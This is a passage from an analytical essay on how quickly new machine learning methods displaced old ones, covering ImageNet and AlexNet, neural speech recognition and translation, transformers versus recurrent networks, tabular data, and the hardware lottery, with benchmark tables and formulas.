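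Deep networks also needed more data. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes how crowd workers labelled the more than 14 million images of ImageNet, which appeared in 2009 and became the basis of an annual contest in 2010. AlexNet had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's 1989 network, and trained on 1.2 million of these images, about 165 times as many examples. Much of the 23-year preparation lag was therefore a wait for data and chips, and a method that arrived after them could have been ready much sooner.

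### Vision

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could give five answers for each image, because a picture labeled "strawberry" might also show an apple. The top-5 error is the share of images for which all five answers were wrong.

| Year | Winner's top-5 error | Entries using deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | none |
| 2011 | 25.8% | none |
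| 2012 | 16.4% | one |
| 2013 | 11.7% | the vast majority |
| 2014 | 6.7% | almost all |

AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, was the only deep entry in 2012. *Deep Image* (2015) lists the runner-up's error as 26.2 percent. AlexNet's was almost ten points lower, a gap about four times the previous year's improvement. (Some accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3 percent, but that was a version trained with extra images.) The runner-up also did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, which suggests that the older approach had stalled, though the organisers had changed some of the categories.

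*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as saying that mainstream vision researchers had largely abandoned convolutional networks until 2012. All three had an interest in telling the story that way, but the absence of deep networks from the 2010 and 2011 ImageNet competitions supports their account.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, shows that AlexNet displaced hand-designed features more than kernels. The winners of 2010 and 2011 described each image with hand-designed formulas, such as SIFT, which records the directions of edges in small patches, and then passed the descriptions to an SVM. The 2011 winner used a linear SVM, without the kernel trick, and the 2012 runner-up used another kind of linear classifier. Kernels were already impractical at this scale, because comparing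 every pair of 1.2 million images would have required about 720 billion kernel values. AlexNet learned its features from the raw colours of the pixels.

Deep networks went from one contest entry to a large majority of entries in a single year. Contest teams switch faster than most researchers because they want to win and can see exactly what beat them. Deep networks probably took another year or two to become the majority approach across vision research.

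### Speech

Deep networks won in speech recognition before they won the ImageNet contest. The incumbent in speech was a pair of statistical models, not a kernel method. A hidden Markov model tracked the order of the sounds, and a Gaussian mixture used a blend of bell curves to describe the audio that each hidden state tends to produce.

A neural network can replace the Gaussian mixture and leave the rest of the system alone. It takes in a short stretch of audio and estimates how probable each state is. The hidden Markov model needs the probability the other way round, which follows from Bayes' rule:

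P(audio | state) ∝ P(state | audio) / P(state)

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 30 percent to a state that occurs 1 percent of the time and 40 percent to one that occurs 10 percent of the time. Dividing each probability by the state's frequency gives the rarer state a score of 30 and the more common one a score of 4. Hervé Bourlard, Nelson Morgan and others built hybrids of this kind around 1990, but their small networks did not displace the mixtures.

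In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft used deep networks to cut the share of words transcribed wrongly on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. In November 2012 Hinton and colleagues from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint paper comparing deep networks with earlier methods on several speech recognition tasks.

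| Task | Hours of training audio | Error, Gaussian mixture | Error, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% |

The relative improvement ranged from 7 percent on broadcast news to 32 percent on Switchboard. A Gaussian mixture needed about 2,000 hours of audio to reach an error rate of 18.6 percent on Switchboard, more than six times as much as the network needed for a similar result. These four groups had developed the method and were not neutral judges of it, but the companies among them also relied on it in their products. Google and Microsoft put deep networks into speech services in 2012, and Apple switched Siri to them in 2014.

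The hidden Markov model remained in most of these systems for several more years. Researchers could therefore adopt the new method by replacing one component while still using their existing software and recordings, which must have made the change easier.

### Translation

Neural translation started later and progressed faster. Two Spanish groups had built small neural translators in 1997, but only for artificial tasks. Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom at Oxford revived the idea in 2013, and in 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google built a complete system from two LSTMs. One compressed the English sentence into a list of numbers, and the other generated a French sentence from them.

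Five such systems working together scored 34.8 on BLEU, the usual measure of overlap with human translations. That beat a standard phrase-based system, which scored 33.3, but not the best system on the same test, which scored 37.0. The same year, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio added attention, which let the second network draw on individual words of the original and helped especially with long sentences.

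The main public contest in machine translation was the annual shared task at WMT, a workshop that later became a conference. According to a later summary by Philipp Koehn, a co-creator of the statistical toolkit Moses, the 2015 contest had one purely neural entry, which was competitive but lost to statistical systems overall. In 2016 neural systems won for almost all language pairs. The University of Edinburgh's system came first or joint first in seven of the eight directions it entered, counting only teams that used just the supplied training data. In 2017 nearly all the entries were neural.

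Google switched at about the same time, introducing a neural system for Chinese to English in September 2016 and extending it in November to translation between English and eight other languages. In Google's own tests, in which people rated translations of isolated sentences, the new system made about 60 percent fewer errors on average. Whole documents are harder to translate, so that figure probably overstates the improvement. Google had used its own statistical system across the site for only nine years. Systran also released a neural translator in late 2016.

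### Preparation lags and takeover times

These dates follow the same rules as those for statistical methods.

| Change | First working form | Decisive win | Majority | Preparation lag | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks to SVMs | 1992 | none clear | about 2000 | – | – |
| Vision to deep networks | 1989 | 2012 | 2013–2015 | 23 years | 1–3 years |
| Speech to deep networks | about 1990 | 2011 | 2013–2014 | about 21 years | 2–3 years |
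| Translation to deep networks | 2013–2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2–3 years | about 1 year |

The majority dates for vision and speech are estimates that could be off by a year or so. The lag for translation is the most debatable. LSTMs date from 1997, and by 2013 translation researchers could adopt networks, software and graphics processors that others had spent years developing. If the lag started with the Spanish systems of 1997, it would be 19 years, close to the other two. The choice of starting point hardly affects the takeover times, which are all short.

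The three cases are also less independent than they look. Hinton helped write both AlexNet and the joint paper on speech, and Sutskever worked on both AlexNet and the first large neural translator. Success in one field gave researchers in others a reason to try deep networks. All three cases involve images, sound or text, and deep networks did not displace tree-based methods on tables of business or medical records.

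### Why papers changed later than benchmarks

Counts of papers suggest a slower change. Wang and colleagues' study of algorithms in ACL papers links two algorithms whenever a paper mentions both, then scores each by its position in the resulting network. SVMs first appeared in these papers in 2000, for a single task. By 2004, researchers were applying them to parsing, summarisation, sentiment analysis and many other tasks, and their scores had peaked. SVMs then ranked first on all four of the study's measures every year from 2008 to 2015. Their scores fell sharply after that, and recurrent networks and word2vec, a neural method for representing words as lists of numbers, took the lead in 2016.

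SVMs were thus still the best-connected algorithm in language research three years after AlexNet. But AlexNet recognised photographs, so it gave language researchers little direct reason to switch. Neural networks matched statistical translation in 2014 and 2015 and clearly beat it in 2016, the same year they reached the top of the ranking, so the ACL literature was hardly late relative to wins in its own field.

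Counting how often a method appears beside other algorithms can also mislead, because a method that everyone compares their work against will appear often even when few people still prefer it. Wang, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Motivations for Algorithm Mention in the Domain of Natural Language Processing*, trained a model to classify why authors mention an algorithm. Between 2007 and 2014, a growing share of the papers that mentioned SVMs did so only to use them or only to compare them with something else. Both motives declined after 2015, while papers that merely described SVMs became more common.

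Wang, Xiang and Zhang suspect that SVMs had become a baseline for deep learning. This can explain only the end of the period, since LSTMs didn't appear in ACL papers until 2013. Their model also often misclassified comparisons as uses, so the split between the two is uncertain.

Some papers used both methods. *Deep Learning using Linear Support Vector Machines* (2013) describes a common combination, in which a deep network learned the features and an SVM made the final decision. A search for "SVM" would count such a paper toward kernel methods, although the deep network was the most important part.

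The largest of the counts that put SVMs first gives little evidence of when deep networks overtook them. *The Top 10 Topics in Machine Learning Revisited* (Glauner, Du and colleagues, 2017) used a program to extract key phrases from 53,526 abstracts published between January 2007 and June 2016. "Support vector machine" came first and "neural network" second. But the study combined all the years into one ranking. About 60 percent of the period came before AlexNet's win, so SVMs could have ranked first even if everyone had stopped using them in 2013.

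The choice of publications adds further delay. Journals supplied 73 percent of the abstracts that Glauner and colleagues used, and a journal paper can appear a year or more after its authors finish the work. Conferences publish faster, and deep-learning researchers founded their own, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), in 2013. Bao, Lu and Li (2026) found in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* that the topics of two older conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, gradually converged with ICLR's.

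In *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning*, Borges and Cajueiro (2023) grouped 168,757 publications by topic. Deep-learning topics grew most in the last five to eight years of their data, from about 2015, and they date language research's move to neural networks to that year as well. Computer vision's share of publications fell from between a quarter and a third in the 1990s to about 10 percent, although vision research had not shrunk to match. Borges and Cajueiro attribute the fall to researchers' turn towards learned features. Papers on recognising images with deep networks may be counted under deep learning, in which case the fall partly reflects how completely deep networks had taken over vision.

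## How long did transformers take to overtake recurrent networks?

Recurrent networks decisively overtook statistical systems in machine translation in 2016, and Google Translate began using an LSTM model that autumn. Less than a year later, in June 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, which uses no recurrence.

### Why recurrent networks train slowly

A recurrent network updates its memory by the rule

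hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the word at position t and hₜ is the memory after reading it. The network can't compute h₁₀₀ until it has h₉₉, which needs h₉₈, and so on back to the first word. A text of a thousand words takes a thousand steps in a row, and backpropagation then has to go through them in reverse. Each step is too small to occupy a graphics processor. Training on many texts side by side uses more of the chip, but long texts soon fill its memory.

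Long distances between words are a related problem, because the error signal has to travel back through every step between them.

### Attention as an addition to recurrent translators

Early neural translators made the problem worse because the network that read the sentence (the encoder) passed a list of numbers to the network that wrote the translation (the decoder), and that list was the same length whether the sentence had five words or 50.

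Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept the encoder's memory at every word and let the decoder choose among these memories. Before writing word i, the decoder gives each source word j a relevance score eᵢⱼ and calculates

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The αᵢⱼ are the weights, and cᵢ is the weighted sum of the encoder's hidden states. When translating "European Economic Area" into French, the network gave the most weight to "Area" to produce "zone", then moved back one word at a time for the two adjectives.

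In an English-to-French translation test, with training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8. Without attention, the network's translations of long sentences tended to drift from the original meaning. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker", and the network ended it with the French for "according to his state of health". Moses, the statistical toolkit, still scored higher, at 33.3. Longer training raised the attention network's score to 28.5, and it slightly beat Moses on sentences that contained only words in the network's vocabulary.

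Attention soon became a standard part of neural translators, including Google's. But the encoder and decoder were still recurrent, so training was still slow.

### The transformer's first results

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept attention and removed the recurrent networks. In a transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares each word's query with the keys of all the words and blends their values accordingly:

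Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Softmax is the formula given above for αᵢⱼ. Suppose dₖ is 4 and a word's query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with three keys. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent.

The division keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. Without it, softmax could put nearly all the weight on one word, which would leave almost no error signal to learn from.

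Within a layer, the output for one word doesn't depend on the output for any other, so the chip can process all the words together. The layers still run one after another, but their number doesn't depend on the length of the text. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the transformer adds a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position. During training, the decoder can also process all positions at once, because the correct translation is already available and a mask hides later words. In use, it still produces one word at a time.

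Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention and recurrent layers for a text of n words, each represented by d numbers. The entries show how each quantity grows with n and d, ignoring constant factors.

| Layer | Steps in a row | Longest path between two words | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | n | n | n × d² |
| Attention | 1 | 1 | n² × d |

With a representation dimension d of 512, a recurrent layer needs about 13 million operations for a 50-word sentence, while an attention layer needs 1.3 million. For a 5,000-word text, the attention layer needs more, at 12.8 billion operations to the recurrent layer's 1.3 billion. The transformer's first task was translation, mostly of single sentences, so it hardly mattered that attention's operations grow with the square of the text's length.

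The next table compares the transformer with the best recurrent systems on two standard tests. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks.

| System | BLEU, English–German | Training operations | BLEU, English–French | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM translator | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Ensemble of the same | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
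| LSTM with specialised sub-networks | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

In English-to-German translation, the large transformer beat the best recurrent system by about two BLEU points with an eighth of the computation. The small transformer also beat that system, after 12 hours of training on eight graphics processors. The English-to-French result is less clear. The small transformer scored below all three recurrent systems. The large one scored 41.8 according to the paper's abstract and results table, but 41.0 according to the main text, which would put it slightly below the recurrent ensemble. In parsing, the transformer scored 91.3 percent, slightly below the 91.7 percent of a recurrent network trained on the same sentences.

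A few weeks before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers published another challenger to recurrent networks, a translator made of convolutional layers, which also process all positions at once. It scored 25.2 on English to German, above Google's single LSTM translator. A forecaster in May 2017 who thought recurrence would lose might well have expected convolution to replace it.

The transformer's decisive win in translation can reasonably be dated to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and later results soon strengthened the case. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports a large transformer that reached 29.3 BLEU on English to German after 85 minutes of training on 16 machines. The 2017 model had taken three and a half days on one machine, so training was about 59 times as fast with 16 times as many machines. Researchers can also divide the training of recurrent networks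 among machines, so only part of the gain is due to attention.

### From translation to other language tasks

Most of the leading WMT entries in 2018 were transformers, but recurrent networks were still advancing elsewhere in language research. That year, ELMo, a pair of LSTM language models trained on a large amount of ordinary text, improved results on many tasks when researchers fed its output into their own systems.

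OpenAI's GPT, released in June 2018, applied the same idea to a transformer. It learned to predict the next word in several thousand books, and OpenAI then adjusted the whole network to each task. Google's BERT followed in October and learned by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tests that appeared the same year, shows how quickly scores rose:

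| System | Date | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with ELMo | early 2018 | 68.9 |
| GPT | June 2018 | 72.8 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 80.5 |
| RoBERTa, a retrained BERT | July 2019 | 88.5 |

People scored 87.1. Much of the increase came from larger models and more text, but OpenAI also tested the effect of the architecture. When it replaced GPT's transformer with an LSTM and trained it the same way, the average score across tasks fell by 5.6 points. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) cites five state-of-the-art language models from 2018 and 2019, all transformers.

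Practical systems changed more slowly. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a set of tests for comparing computer hardware, includes Google's LSTM translator to represent the many applications of recurrent networks, even though the transformer was more accurate. In 2020 Google said that its translation service combined a transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder. Both kinds of decoder have to produce one word at a time, and the recurrent kind did so faster.

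### Evidence from abstracts

In *Citations Are Late*, Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026) traced the shift from recurrent networks to transformers through 39,116 computational linguistics papers posted to arXiv from 2013 to 2022. They selected 23,567 papers on sequence modelling and used a language model to record, from each title and abstract, the paper's architecture, whether its method assumed recurrence, whether the paper disputed the need for recurrence, and whether it reported limitations of recurrent networks.

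The share of papers using recurrent models peaked at 43 percent in 2016 and fell to 7 percent by 2022, while the transformer's share rose from nothing to 47 percent. The count also includes papers that used other methods. Among papers that used one or the other, transformers made up 87 percent in 2022. If both shares had changed at constant rates, they would have crossed between 2019 and 2020.

Newcomers probably account for much of the change. Zhu and Rzeszotarski note that the ACL Anthology doubled in size between 2018 and 2023, so half of its papers dated from the years when transformers were taking over.

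Ustyuzhanin and colleagues also wanted to know whether abstracts could give early warning of a paradigm shift. Their main signal, belief adoption, is

A(t) = papers that assume recurrence / papers to which the question applies

for each quarter t. They set an alarm in advance for when the smoothed share stayed more than two standard deviations above its earlier average for two quarters in a row. The share rose from an average of about 20 percent to 61 percent in the first quarter of 2016, which set off the alarm five quarters before Vaswani and colleagues published.

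The main comparison for this signal is a citation index that measures whether later papers cite a work instead of its predecessors. The index needs five years of citations, so it couldn't be calculated for a 2017 paper until 2022. The abstracts gave a signal 25 quarters earlier, but 20 of those quarters are the index's waiting period. Waiting also would not have helped, because the index stayed close to zero throughout the change.

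The five-quarter lead is much weaker evidence of predictive power than it seems, because belief adoption rises when more researchers rely on recurrent networks. The 2016 alarm therefore reflected the LSTM's success. A forecaster would have learned from it that the field had a dominant method, but not what might replace that method or when. The other two signals, disputes about recurrence and reports of its limitations, come closer to measuring dissatisfaction, and neither reached its alarm level.

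Ustyuzhanin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35,265 computer-vision papers from 2010 to 2019. Hand-designed features fell from 45 to 1 percent, and deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79 percent. In this field, disputes about the old method did set off an alarm, but not until the first quarter of 2013, one quarter after AlexNet. The other vision alarms came in 2014. Doubt did not measurably rise before the breakthrough in either field.

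The classifications look fairly reliable. Two people independently labelled about 100 of the language abstracts without seeing the models' answers. When both thought the question applied, they agreed 92 percent of the time on whether a paper relied on recurrence. They agreed less often on whether the question applied at all, and two reviews of their 29 disagreements reached the same answer in only 16. The language models' majority answer matched the final labels for 74 percent of all the abstracts and 88 percent of those within scope.

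The signal also separated the relevant papers from a control group far better than a count of words such as "attention" and "transformer", but the word count was bound to fail because every control paper contained such a word. A more useful test was to train a word-based classifier on papers up to 2017 and apply it to papers from 2019 onwards. Its accuracy score fell from 0.91 to 0.71 (0.5 is chance), and almost all of its most informative words changed. A forecaster who searches for the next paradigm by name has the same problem, because the important words may not exist yet.

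Ustyuzhanin and colleagues already knew the outcomes of the two changes they chose, and so did the language model that read the abstracts. They told the model to use no outside knowledge and to quote evidence for its judgements. An audit of 79 positive labels found support for all of them, but it can't rule out some influence from hindsight.

### Preparation lags and takeover times

The first working form could be the recurrent translator with attention in 2014, but recurrence still did much of the work in that system. A better candidate dates from 2016, when four Google researchers used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed replacing recurrent networks in translation. Under the rule used for the earlier cases, the dates are roughly these:

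| Task | First working form | Decisive win | Majority | Preparation lag | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2016–2017 | 2017 | 2018 | 0–1 years | about 1 year |
| Language understanding | 2016 | 2018 | 2019–2020 | about 2 years | 1–2 years |

Recurrent networks had become a small minority by 2022, about five years after transformers won decisively in translation. The dates for reaching a majority are estimates based on contests, benchmarks and shares of papers. Counting from 2014 would lengthen the lags to three and four years.

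### How much better was the transformer?

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes on the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers with the same number of weights, but did worse on later ones. A comparison on short texts could therefore have missed much of the difference.

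Model size is only one basis for comparison. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked how much computation each architecture needs to reach the same loss. They trained small models of both kinds and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of computation:

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

L is the loss, C is the number of training operations, and 1.9 is the estimated loss of even a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's training compute nearly doubles the advantage, since 10^0.28 is about 1.9.

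| Comparison | How many times less computation the transformer needs |
|---|---|
| Weakest performance level compared | 7.9 |
| Strongest performance level compared | 29 |
| Typical budget of a notable model in 2017, extrapolated | about 77 |
| Typical budget in 2023, extrapolated | 352 |

The transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grew with the compute budget. Later refinements mattered much less. Four changes made to the transformer after 2017 together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33 at small scale, and they barely changed the slope of the scaling curve.

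The evidence that the advantage grows is stronger than the evidence for its size. Even the 2017 figure is an extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and the large model of 2017 had 213 million. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent in each direction, their estimate of the total gain from all improvements by 2023, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860.

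Their LSTM was a plain, one-layer network without attention, so it was weaker than the LSTM translators that the transformer displaced. They also left out newer recurrent designs. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that one of these needs less computation than a transformer to reach the same loss. But their passages were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that longer ones would have favoured the transformer more.

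### Spotting a superior method early

The transformer was fairly easy to recognise because it was already ahead in small experiments. The two curves cross at around 10¹³ operations when extended far below the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested. One of the chips that trained the 2017 model could perform that many operations in about a second, so the transformer would have done better in almost any serious test.

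Another method with the same advantage in slope could overtake the incumbent much later. If it needed ten times as much computation as the incumbent in a small test, it would draw level only after the budget had grown nearly 4,000-fold. Until then, the incumbent would do better in every comparison at a single size. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such algorithms exist but don't identify one.

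Researchers can test whether a new method has a better scaling slope than transformers by training both at several sizes. This needn't be expensive, since Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. Giving the new method a fair trial is harder, because researchers spent years finding good training settings for transformers, and poor settings could hide its better slope.

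## Why were some displacements fast and others slow or partial?

Deep networks became the majority approach in vision, speech recognition and translation within about three years of their decisive wins. On tables of data, such as bank or hospital records, older methods still outperformed them a decade after AlexNet. Convolutional networks have also stayed competitive in vision since a transformer became a competitor in 2020.

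Five factors might explain the difference: the new method won by a wide margin on a shared public benchmark, it was easy to switch to, it suited the available hardware, there was enough data and computing power for it, and researchers weren't strongly committed to the old method. The partial displacements are the best test, because a factor that was present in them can't be enough by itself to cause a complete displacement.

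### Benchmarks and margins

The fast takeovers by deep networks all followed clear wins on public tests. Neural translators, for example, made up nearly all WMT entries a year after their 2016 win. Change was slower where there was no clear win. Candide and Systran performed roughly equally in DARPA's 1993 tests, and statistical translation took at least another ten years to become the majority approach. SVMs fit this pattern less well because they displaced neural networks without a clear lead on any benchmark, though that displacement was also slow, taking about eight years.

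Researchers who worked on tables had no agreed benchmark for a long time. A bank's table might have one row per customer, with columns for age, income and past debts, and the task is to predict who will fail to repay a loan. The usual method is gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts rows with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is below 30,000, and makes a prediction at the end of each branch. Boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors:

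Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x)

Fₘ is the prediction after m trees, hₘ is the newest tree, and η is a small step size. If the model predicts 200,000 for a house that sold for 250,000, the program trains the next tree to predict the missing 50,000. With η at 0.1, it adds a tenth of that tree's output to the prediction. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular versions of this method.

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, noted that most papers on new deep networks for tables claimed their networks matched or beat trees, but most of these networks seemed to fail on new datasets. There was no standard benchmark, so researchers had a lot of freedom in how they tested their own methods. Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assembled 45 datasets, limited training to 10,000 rows, and tried about 400 combinations of settings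 for each method on each dataset. Trees performed better than the networks, however much the networks were tuned.

Smoothing the target values in the training data made trees much less accurate but hardly affected networks. Real tables therefore seem to contain abrupt jumps that networks miss, such as a change in income at retirement age. Tables also have many useless columns, which reduced the accuracy of simple networks more than that of trees. Deep networks thus performed worse than trees on medium-sized tables, which is why they had not displaced trees there by 2022, and a better benchmark only made this clearer.

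TabPFN, a transformer trained on artificial tables, changed this. It takes the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to be predicted, and produces its answers in one pass without further training. The first version could handle 1,000 rows, and the second, published in 2025, could handle 10,000.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. On the full set, CatBoost came first when each method used its single best settings, but the top three were LightGBM and two neural networks when each method could combine predictions from several settings. TabPFN's second version won by a wide margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it. Several members of the team had developed methods in the comparison, including TabPFN, but they published their code and results for others to check.

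Evidence from 2026 favours the pretrained networks more strongly. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a competitor to TabPFN, reports that deep networks can now match or beat trees on tables with up to 100,000 rows. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers default and on six of seven for predicting how much lenders lose. But *Beyond IID* (2026) found that well-tuned conventional methods still beat openly available pretrained models on large tables and on grouped data, where a model might have to predict outcomes at a hospital that was not in its training data.

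*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the model's developer, Prior Labs, claims first place on seven benchmarks. In the same report, however, carefully tuned ordinary neural networks did best on large, grouped and time-ordered tables. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) tested the older TabPFN-3 on medical data. XGBoost beat it on two sets of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759, but lost on small datasets about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer.

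Deep networks clearly outperformed other methods on small tabular datasets in about 2025, 13 years after AlexNet. None of these studies measured which methods companies and hospitals use, so it's too early to date a takeover.

### Convolutional networks and Vision Transformers

Computer vision had a shared benchmark throughout, but the transformer's lead over convolutional networks didn't last. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and processes them much as a language transformer processes words. When researchers first trained it on a very large collection of labelled images, it matched ResNets, a common kind of convolutional network, with a quarter to half of the computation.

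Other researchers then improved convolutional networks. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a modernised design that performed as well as or better than transformers of similar size and ran slightly faster. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested the common belief that convolutional networks fall behind transformers when there is enough data. They trained networks of increasing size on billions of labelled images, and the best classified 90.4 percent of ImageNet images correctly. For each amount of training computation, the results were about as good as those published for Vision Transformers. They did not train the transformers themselves, so differences in training could hide a modest gap, but a large one is unlikely.

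Researchers could also combine convolution with attention. *CoAtNet* (2021) presents a hybrid that matched one of the best Vision Transformers with less than a quarter of the computation.

Language teams that kept using recurrent networks fell further behind teams using transformers as computing budgets rose, while vision teams that kept using convolution could catch up by improving their network designs.

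### The cost of switching

Deep networks spread quickly in speech recognition partly because they were easy to adopt. Researchers could replace the Gaussian mixture and keep the rest of the system. The same explanation fits the move from recurrent networks to transformers, since teams kept their data and most of their software. The move from rules to statistics required different skills and generally took longer.

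But vision researchers switched to deep networks in one to three years, even though they had to give up their hand-designed features and learn to train networks on graphics processors. A large performance advantage can evidently make up for a difficult switch. Switching to the Vision Transformer was easy, since a team could try one with the same images, labels and chips, but many teams still had good reason to keep convolution.

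TabPFN is also easy to try, since it needs no training on the new table. Erickson and colleagues suspect that practitioners mostly stay with trees because software for deep networks is less reliable and less well maintained. This is their impression rather than a survey result, but it's plausible for a bank that has to keep a model running for years.

Switching can also mean losing something that the old method provides. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method in medicine, models the probability p of an outcome as

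log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each coefficient b measures how strongly one factor is associated with the outcome when the others stay the same. If x₁ is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, and b₁ is 0.69, smokers have about twice the odds of the disease, because e^0.69 is about 2. A deep network might predict the disease more accurately without giving a doctor a figure like this.

In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of scientific papers from 1990 to 2025 for 255 terms connected with machine learning. Of the 4.9 million papers that contained at least one of these terms, 11 percent mentioned logistic regression, more than any other technique. "Neural network" appeared in 7 percent and "deep learning" in 4 percent.

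The 11 percent covers all 36 years, so it does not show that logistic regression is still the leading method today. The method's share of each year's papers has been falling since 2016, and the number of papers using it is now growing more slowly than the rest of the literature in the health and social sciences. Its survival is also weak evidence that deep networks failed to displace it, because estimating the effect of smoking is a different task from predicting who will fall ill.

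Méndez Isla and colleagues also report that the share of papers mentioning convolutional networks fell after 2021, and they suggest that transformers made these networks redundant for many tasks. The results on ImageNet don't support that explanation for image recognition. Papers about large language models multiplied in the same years, which would have reduced that share even if no vision researcher had switched to transformers.

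### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that some research ideas win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep networks, which spend most of their time multiplying large matrices. Ordinary processors do this slowly because data has to move back and forth between them and memory. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

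Deep networks owed their success partly to luck, because they relied on graphics processors that companies had developed for games and films. Hooker makes the broader claim that the fit between hardware, software and algorithm has disproportionately determined how quickly AI paradigms change. The transformer is evidence for this claim, since it makes fuller use of graphics processors than a recurrent network can.

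Other cases count against the claim. Symbolic AI had specialized computers in the 1980s, called Lisp machines, but statistical methods running on ordinary computers displaced it. Deep networks benefited from graphics processors from 2012, but tree-based models running on ordinary processors outperformed them on tabular data for another ten years. Facebook's 2017 convolutional translator also suited graphics processors, but the transformer surpassed it within weeks.

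Counting operations instead of hours gives a rough test of whether the transformer won only because of the chips, since a slow chip raises the hours but not the number of operations. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, transformers also needed far fewer operations than LSTMs, so the chips cannot explain the whole advantage. The chips may still have contributed indirectly, because faster experiments gave researchers more chances to improve the transformer.

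Hooker discusses capsule networks, which researchers proposed in 2017 to recognise objects seen from unusual angles, as an idea that the available hardware may have held back. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard networks. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded with better hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that such questions are hard to answer.

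*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that the dominant paradigm also influences which hardware companies build. According to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers prefer methods they expect to last. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in stages instead of writing it word by word. The hardware clearly came first in 2012, but by 2017 companies were designing chips for neural networks, so it's harder to tell which influenced the other.

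### Data and computing power

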